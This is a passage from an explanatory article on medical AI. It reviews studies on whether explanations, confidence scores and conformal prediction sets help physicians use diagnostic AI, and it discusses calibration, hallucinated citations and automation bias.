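| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The plain-language explanation produced the largest average gain because the classifier was usually right. If the explanation's effects stayed the same, laypeople would do worse with it than with no AI once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 61 per cent (21.1 ÷ 34.5). The explanations rarely invented features. In one example, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed to a real warning sign, that the mole's two halves didn't match. Laypeople found vague explanations more convincing, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of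 medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

The physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph without the patient's history. Their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent with it. The plain-language explanation raised their accuracy least, by 17.7 points, and the prediction alone raised it most, though the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the plain-language explanation than without AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw.

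Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient. That is plausible, but accuracy of 11.5 per cent can't fall far. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy would stay the same, although the AI had misled her.

To separate training from task difficulty, the researchers gave 320 medical students the physicians' task. After adjustment, the share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But the study counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right, which would include a student who didn't know the diagnosis and ignored the AI. The comparison therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge and can't show how much clinical training protects against deference.

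Half the participants saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who received the plain-language explanation, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is about four people. Final accuracy was about the same with either order.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the sentence?

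The language model also cited two papers for the woman's physician, who can check that each exists by searching for its title. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that general models produced on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. More than half of the references had an error, and more than one in four matched no real publication. Of the references GPT produced, 27 per cent were invented, compared with 50 per cent of Grok's. Many of the invented references looked genuine because they had plausible authors, real journal names and page numbers.

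In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, was the only AI tool that returned no invented citations. The study could not determine how OpenEvidence avoids them, but suggests that it may search existing collections of papers. A search of PubMed, the standard index of medical research, found 31 relevant papers that none of the AI tools returned.

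A model can cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim. It might, for example, cite a trial showing that a drug eases breathlessness in heart failure as evidence that the drug prolongs life. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* counts any output that its source material doesn't support as a hallucination, so an answer with a real reference can still contain one. A hospital choosing a tool should ask for both the rate of invented references and the rate of unsupported sentences, because the first doesn't measure the second. Abdulnour checked for support when he read OpenEvidence's sources before keeping his patient on broad-spectrum antibiotics.

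### What a physician can check

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, recommend checking an answer against physiology, guidelines and the patient's circumstances, and checking the source and date of its evidence. The woman's physician can look at her ankles, confirm the old heart attack in the record, and read the two papers to see whether the patients studied resembled a 71-year-old with a fever.

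Omissions are harder to find, because an answer can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true. Pan and colleagues describe a fluent summary for a breathless patient that leaves out a recent change of medication. The physician can find the gap only by going back to the record or the patient. In the woman's case, none of the four reasons given for heart failure accounts for her fever.

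The text also can't show which reasons affected the answer or what the model would have said without the crew's guess. Its tone and any stated percentage are poor guides to whether the answer is right, as the next section explains. But the physician can run her own hint test by deleting "probably heart failure" from the notes and asking again in a new conversation. She should try each version several times because answers vary between runs. If the model stops suggesting heart failure whenever the line is missing, it was largely repeating the crew's guess.

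### Can the reasons be useful if they are not the real ones?

A physician can judge whether a colleague's argument is sound without knowing how the colleague arrived at it. A language model's stated reasons can be useful in the same way. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating them as sufficient evidence of how a model works.

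This defence works best when the text contains everything needed to check the conclusion. If a model recommends 900 milligrams of a drug because the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram and the patient weighs 60 kilograms, the physician can check the weight, the guideline and the multiplication. These checks are valid whether or not the model calculated the dose in that order.

Most diagnoses are different, because they depend on weighing all the evidence, and a list of reasons for one diagnosis normally leaves out the evidence for the others. The explanation of the harmless mole, for example, left out how often harmless moles look irregular, which a reader needed to know. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model can be correct and complete even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer, so faithfulness needs a separate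 test.

The woman's physician can get more from the model by also asking it for the strongest argument for pneumonia. The answer will probably include the fever and the shadow on the X-ray, and it may suggest a finding the physician hasn't looked for. Since the model can produce an argument for either diagnosis, the physician still needs the blood test and the ultrasound to choose between them.

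## What does a model's confidence mean for one patient?

The woman's physician can correctly read the classifier's confidence of 0.87 as an 87 per cent chance of pneumonia only if about 87 in 100 patients with the same figure turn out to have pneumonia, and if nothing the model left out makes pneumonia more or less likely in her than in them.

### When 80 per cent means 60

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's probabilities as calibrated when predictions given a probability of 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent probability of disease and 60 of them have it, the model overstates their risk by 20 percentage points. Nobody could detect this error from one patient, who either has the disease or doesn't.

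A hospital can check by grouping past patients according to the probability the model gave them.

| Stated probability | Patients | Had the disease | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 35 | 15 points |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points in this example fall below it, because the disease was rarer than the model predicted. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

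ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (patients in the group ÷ all patients) × |observed frequency − stated probability|

Each group contains a third of the patients, so the ECE is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.15.

The ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a language model whose score for extracting findings rose from 0.819 to 0.986 during training, while its average confidence stayed near 0.84. Its ECE got worse because the model had become more accurate than its confidence suggested. A reliability diagram would show that the model was underconfident.

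Calibration is also separate from ranking. The AUROC in the example is 0.74, and it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the hospital replaced the three probabilities with 10, 35 and 60 per cent, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would still be 0.74. A model that gave all 300 patients a probability of 35 per cent would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would not rank any patient above another. A physician needs good ranking to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, but she needs an accurate probability to compare a patient's risk with a treatment threshold.

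### Where the 0.87 comes from

An image classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the woman's film scored 1.9 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is e^1.9 ÷ (e^1.9 + e^0), or 0.87. The formula ensures that the probabilities add up to 1, but Hullman and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure they match reality.

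Developers can often correct the probabilities afterwards. In temperature scaling, they divide every score by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit the outcomes of patients held out of training. Dividing the woman's scores by 2 would lower her probability from 0.87 to 0.72. With two labels, this doesn't change how the patients rank, so a developer can improve the calibration without affecting the AUROC.

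Dataset shift can make a corrected confidence score wrong again. Suppose a score of 0.87 was correct at a hospital where half of the patients who had an X-ray had pneumonia, but only 10 per cent of those X-rayed in the emergency department have it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds fall by a factor of nine, and an emergency patient with the same X-ray has a 43 per cent chance of pneumonia.

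Even a perfectly calibrated probability is an average over all the patients who receive the same score. Suppose the risk score gives 1,000 patients a 4 per cent chance of needing intensive care, and 40 of them need it. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 take beta-blockers, and 12 of those need intensive care, compared with 28 of the other 900. The 4 per cent is correctly calibrated, but the risk for a patient on a beta-blocker is 12 per cent. Hullman and colleagues show that a physician with information the model lacks can therefore make worse decisions if she trusts a calibrated figure over her own information. Developers can try to calibrate a model within every group and combination of groups, but this takes more data than they usually have.

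### Uncertain patients and unfamiliar ones

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty by their source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If fluid and infection look the same on the woman's film, the uncertainty is aleatoric. More training films wouldn't separate the two diagnoses, but a blood test or an ultrasound might. If the training data contained no bedside films, the uncertainty is epistemic. Adding them would reduce it, and until then the physician should give the classifier's answer less weight.

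A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish these situations, and it can miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. Softmax only compares the diagnoses on the model's list with one another, so it can't indicate that a film is unlike anything in the training data. If someone uploaded a knee X-ray, the classifier would still divide its probability between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and one of them might get 0.99.

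This can happen with the two-input model for the man with an infection, which calculated log-odds as −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × lactate. Suppose nobody in its training data had a lactate above 5. For a 70-year-old with a lactate of 12, the log-odds are 7.1 and the predicted risk is 99.9 per cent. Such a patient may well be very ill, but the model produces that figure by extrapolating beyond its training data. If a clerk typed a lactate of 30 instead of 3.0, the predicted risk would be even closer to 100 per cent. An image classifier ends with a similar calculation, so an unusual film can also produce an extreme probability.

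One partial remedy is to train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This fails if they have all learned the same shortcut, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

### How to build a list of diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one at a chosen rate across many patients. For a rate of 90 per cent, a hospital could proceed as follows:

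1. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

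Suppose a model that covers four diagnoses gives these probabilities for a breathless patient:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The list is pneumonia and heart failure. For a patient with a probability of 0.90 for pneumonia, the list would contain only pneumonia. If the four probabilities were 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, all four diagnoses would be on the list.

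The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order. So the chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 is at least 90 per cent. (For n past patients, the cutoff's rank is n + 1 times the chosen rate, rounded up.) The model's probabilities don't need to be right. A poor model produces longer lists, which can still include the true diagnosis at the chosen rate, as a list of every possible diagnosis always would.

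### What the 90 per cent covers

The guarantee applies across many patients like those the hospital scored. It does not mean that this patient's disease has a 90 per cent probability of being on her list. Even an introduction to the method, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), makes this mistake when it describes a 95 per cent set containing diagnoses B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading and compare it with a common misinterpretation of confidence intervals.

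The guarantee can also hold overall while the lists work badly for one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have standing X-rays, and their lists contain the true diagnosis 94 per cent of the time. For the other 100, who have bedside X-rays, the rate is 54 per cent. The lists are right for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, which is the promised 90 per cent, but they miss the diagnosis in almost half of the patients with bedside X-rays, who are the sickest. A hospital can build the lists separately for bedside X-rays if it has enough of them with known diagnoses. If the patients change after the hospital has set its threshold, the guarantee may no longer hold for anyone.

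The guarantee is also less dependable when a hospital sets its threshold from few scored patients. It averages over many possible samples of past patients, but a hospital typically draws one sample and then uses the threshold for months. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to microscope images of colon tissue, with a target of 90 per cent. When the threshold was set from only ten images, 19 per cent of attempts produced sets that contained the right label less than 85 per cent of the time. With 200 images this problem disappeared. By the mathematics behind the guarantee, a hospital that scores 99 patients and aims for 90 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of ending up below 85 per cent.

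A list also omits information that a physician needs. Pneumonia and heart failure appear side by side, although the model's probability for one was nearly twice that for the other. Pulmonary embolism is missing because its probability was only 5 per cent, but an untreated embolism can kill, so many physicians would test for it even at that probability. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out critical conditions that would make a treatment risky. A set built from probabilities alone is poorly suited to this because it doesn't account for how much harm a missed diagnosis would do.

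A short list also doesn't prove that the model has seen similar patients. The software builds the list from the model's own probabilities, so if the model gave a knee X-ray a 0.99 probability of pneumonia, the list would contain only pneumonia. The cervical study notes that researchers usually associate the length of the list with ambiguity in the data, not with gaps in the model's knowledge.

The strongest argument for sets is that they can include the right answer even when the model's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers, the set contained the true label for 79.7 per cent of the misclassified samples. For one breast tumour, the set contained three labels that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which suggested the need for a further laboratory test.

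However, much of the 79.7 per cent may follow from the method itself. If a model's first choice is right for 60 of 100 patients and every 90 per cent set includes the first choice, the sets already contain the true diagnosis for those 60. To reach 90, they must also contain it for 30 of the 40 patients for whom the first choice was wrong, or 75 per cent. Whether that helps depends on how many other diagnoses are in each set.

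### How well does a language model's confidence match its accuracy?

A classifier gives a probability for each diagnosis, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for words. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that a language model may present an answer confidently even when its word probabilities are very uncertain. A physician can ask the model for a percentage, but it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text.

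In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical subjects. They then showed each model its own answers and asked it to rate its certainty in each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
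| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of the measured error is noise, because each subject had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always reported 90 per cent confidence would show an average error of about 0.02 by chance.

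These are fairly good results, but they don't show that a physician can use the percentage to pick out the wrong answers. If GPT-5 had given 91 per cent confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been almost zero and its confidence would have been useless as a warning. Boie and colleagues equate an ECE of 0.10 with at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten. That doesn't follow, since a model that gives 80 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time has the same ECE.

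Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, compared models' confidence in right and wrong answers. They gave 12 older models 655 examination questions, each in three wordings, and had the models divide 100 per cent among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1 per cent when the models were right and 74.4 per cent when they were wrong. GPT-4o had one of the larger gaps, with 64.4 per cent for right answers and 59.0 per cent for wrong ones. It was also underconfident, averaging 63 per cent confidence while answering 74 per cent of the questions correctly. A physician who took a low percentage as a sign of error would have doubted many of GPT-4o's right answers and still missed many of its wrong ones.

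Improving calibration doesn't necessarily close that gap. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) improved the calibration of the confidence stated by two small models that answer questions about medical images. But on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, where a physician would most want help, the stated confidence still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with the probability they internally assigned to the letter of their answer. It measured both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The letter's probability scored better for every model, but for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.09 against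 0.10. The method also suits examinations better than practice, because a paragraph of advice has no single answer letter whose probability can be measured.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence during simulated consultations and proposed another that checks the patient's details against the typical symptoms of each disease. It did not test whether health professionals can use the resulting scores, leaving that to future trials.

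A model's tone is no more reliable than the percentages it gives. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined answers written for patients and found almost no correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy (0.124 at most, where 1 is perfect). The models presented 88.4 per cent of their most serious errors with high confidence. The figure was 100 per cent for Grok, 93.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 61.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

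The way researchers score the tests may contribute to this. If a test counts only correct answers, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident* describes a newer test of X-ray reading that gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know". Under this scoring, confident answers gain points on average only if more than half of them are right. Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, did best on reliable and safe answers, although no model won overall.

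### Do physicians decide better when they see the uncertainty?

The medical experiments are small, and none shows a clear improvement in decisions. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone, then with advice from a model that was right 81 per cent of the time, and then with the model's probabilities as well. When the highest probability was below 90 per cent, the clinicians trusted the advice less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probabilities. These reactions are sensible, but the clinicians' accuracy did not improve significantly.

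When the probability was 90 per cent or more, clinicians' accuracy was 1.5 points lower than without probabilities. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this to overreliance. They say in their abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was not statistically significant. They also report that the 1.5-point fall in accuracy was significant but a larger fall of 8.7 points, for low-confidence images, was not, which is hard to reconcile. All the clinicians went through the displays in the same order, and the confidence depended on the image, so practice, tiredness and the difficulty of the images could all have affected the results.

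A warning also has to appear on the cases the model gets wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's label and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong labels. Some of those labels had a low uncertainty score, which would have encouraged the experts to accept them. The study had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores led to more errors or fewer.

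Experiments outside medicine suggest why even an accurate warning may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, as they should, but didn't make better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when its confidence was low, they had nothing better to rely on. In another experiment, hedged answers made people accept less advice overall but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A radiologist warned about a blurred film has the same difficulty, because looking at the blur again gives her no new information.

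A study of ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, was more encouraging. Higher model confidence was associated with better use of a language model's advice, with an odds ratio of 3.82 (1 would mean no association), according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The association was weaker among expert readers. This result doesn't show that displaying confidence helps, because confident answers may have been right more often, which would make accepting them the better choice.

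Evidence on prediction sets is even scarcer. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling experiment in which some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. The second strategy fails whenever the set omits the right label.

The closest test with radiologists used differential diagnoses, which are lists of possible diagnoses, without any guarantee. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments of patient cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists were at higher risk of following wrong advice when a language model gave a differential diagnosis, so a list of alternatives doesn't automatically make its readers more careful.

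Pan and colleagues want physicians to learn to read uncertainty indicators as signals of reliability, not as substitutes for the truth. A hospital can also use these indicators to decide who examines a case. HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025) describes a strategy by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in which the model's prediction alone determines whether a woman is recalled for further tests if that prediction is confident. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

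The researchers set the thresholds on half of a collection of Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018 and tested them on the other half. RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports 6.6 cancers detected and 23.7 women recalled per 1,000 examinations, similar to the rates from the usual reading by two radiologists. Healthcare in Europe shows the mammograms of two women whom the model alone would not have recalled. The model classified both predictions as uncertain, so radiologists would have read both mammograms.

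Using uncertainty this way adds a new judgement instead of having the same person look again. But the test used old examinations, and no radiologist worked under the new arrangement. If the model is confidently wrong about a woman with cancer, no radiologist sees her mammogram, so the strategy is safe only if such errors are rare.

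## Do explanations help physicians notice wrong advice?

Saliency maps, feature scores and written reasons describe a model imperfectly, but they might still help physicians catch its errors. For example, a physician could doubt a label of pneumonia if the saliency map highlights the patient's shoulder. To test this, researchers give physicians some wrong advice and compare how they do with and without explanations.

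### How far wrong advice pulls radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. A program that the radiologists believed was an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

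| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

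The 60-point gap in the first row overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists did without the AI. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60 per cent of cases correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The program also had a heatmap that could be switched off, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without any explanation.

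In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 63 per cent of their ratings without AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 63 per cent both times. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 ratings.

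Wrong advice can also affect where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. They looked at these cancers less often and for less time. An explanation would help a reader in this situation only if it led her to look at the part of the image she had skipped.

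### When a biased model showed its maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations of AI advice in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read written cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and COPD had caused the failure.

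The full set had nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, the first two had no AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. The next six each included an AI prediction, and the last included the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction.

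University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model deliberately biased to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The maps explaining its predictions highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious because the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

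| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

(The 73.0 per cent is the baseline for all participants together.) The maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, after allowing for rounding, but this was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). On this evidence, the maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss, but a full recovery is very unlikely. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, because the intervals around 2.9 and 4.4 overlap a great deal.

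Most of the loss without maps was in specificity, meaning the clinicians accepted diagnoses their patients didn't have. For example, an 85-year-old whose real problem is heart failure could be given antibiotics.

If these averages held elsewhere, a tool without maps would lower overall accuracy once about 20 per cent of its predictions were biased in this way (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With maps, the threshold would be about 33 per cent, but both effects are uncertain, so the difference between the thresholds is a rough guess. The experiment also compared two models rather than right and wrong advice, and the standard model was only reasonably accurate, so its results include some wrong predictions.

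### Trust and confidence can rise without accuracy

In many studies, clinicians report whether an explanation increased their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found seven such studies in medical imaging. Four found higher trust, one was unclear and two found little or no effect. But higher trust is an improvement only if the advice is trustworthy, so the more useful experiments also measured physicians' decisions.

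A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two types of explanation in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. The team showed 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes drawn around the important parts of the X-ray. Others saw global explanations, which put the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists on the team made both types by hand.

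When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The boxes also made physicians quicker to adopt the advice, whether or not it was right. The team calls this "simple trust", meaning that physicians rely on advice without verifying it. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were, so their answers alone would not have revealed the change in their behaviour. Because everyone saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether either type is better than none.

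*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without an explanation. In the study, 223 physicians received advice on eight chest X-rays, half of which had an arrow pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows slightly higher, but neither group became clearly more confident.

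All of the advice was correct, however, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the arrows helped physicians see a shadow or merely made them more compliant. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because one or two errors in eight cases might have made the adviser look incompetent. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice.

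*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used the most detailed explanations. Its classifier checks a close-up image of a skin lesion for features that dermatologists use and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two warning signs. The explanation names those signs and outlines them on the image. This partly answers the objection that a heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found.

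In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions alone, then with the classifier's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2 per cent alone, 72.3 per cent with predictions and 73.2 per cent with explanations added. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the classifier by about 18 per cent.

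When the classifier was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them. Every lesion was either a melanoma or a harmless mole, so agreeing with a wrong prediction meant being wrong, and their accuracy on these images went from 37 to about 32 per cent. This difference could also be chance.

Their trust was not well calibrated either. With explanations, the average trust score was 6.95 when the classifier was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, even though the display showed its certainty. Trust depended much more on agreement, averaging 7.55 when the clinician and the classifier gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't. A clinician is therefore likely to trust the classifier more when they both make the same mistake. The explanations always came last, so some of the rise in trust and confidence may reflect growing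 familiarity with the system.

The table summarises the explanations' effects in these three experiments. For the Johns Hopkins experiment, it compares boxes with examples, and for Gaube and colleagues, it gives the non-radiologists' results. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| | Trust or rating of the advice | Confidence | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
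|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Higher | No clear change | +7.5 points | −2.5 points* |
| Gaube and colleagues | Higher | No clear change | +5.7 points | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | Higher | Higher | +0.9 points* (all advice) | About −5 points* |

A later study also found higher confidence without higher accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements drove it, and provides a written summary. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians felt less mental strain and more confidence with the tool, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The tool combined predictions and explanations, so the study can't separate their effects.

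### Results in favour of explanations

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a clear benefit from explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with AI advice, and their balanced accuracy was 83.8 per cent with explanations and 79.1 per cent without. Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the disease, so the gain must have come from specificity, which works out to about 77 per cent with explanations and 68 per cent without. The specificity of Jabbour's clinicians, by contrast, fell. We can't tell from these averages whether the radiologists rejected more of the AI's false alarms or just accepted more of its correct all-clears.

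Filippo Pesapane and colleagues measured resistance to wrong advice more directly, in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM maps, at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases without maps and 17.8 per cent with them. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9 per cent of altered cases without maps and 17.2 per cent with them.

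These are large effects, but the maps always came in the third reading, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice. The researchers also created the errors by changing the model's recommendations, which may have made the maps unusually helpful. If the maps still came from the model's original calculation, a map could contradict a false recommendation. When a model makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same calculation and may look consistent with the mistake.

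Spitzer and colleagues tested how language-model explanations affect radiologists' use of advice. Lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists did best, and relied on the advice more appropriately, when the model set out its reasoning step by step, perhaps because they could check each step against the image.

Other controlled studies are less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and saliency maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, to be at low risk of bias, so counting studies for and against explanations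 would be a poor way to settle the question.

### Why did the clinicians not notice?

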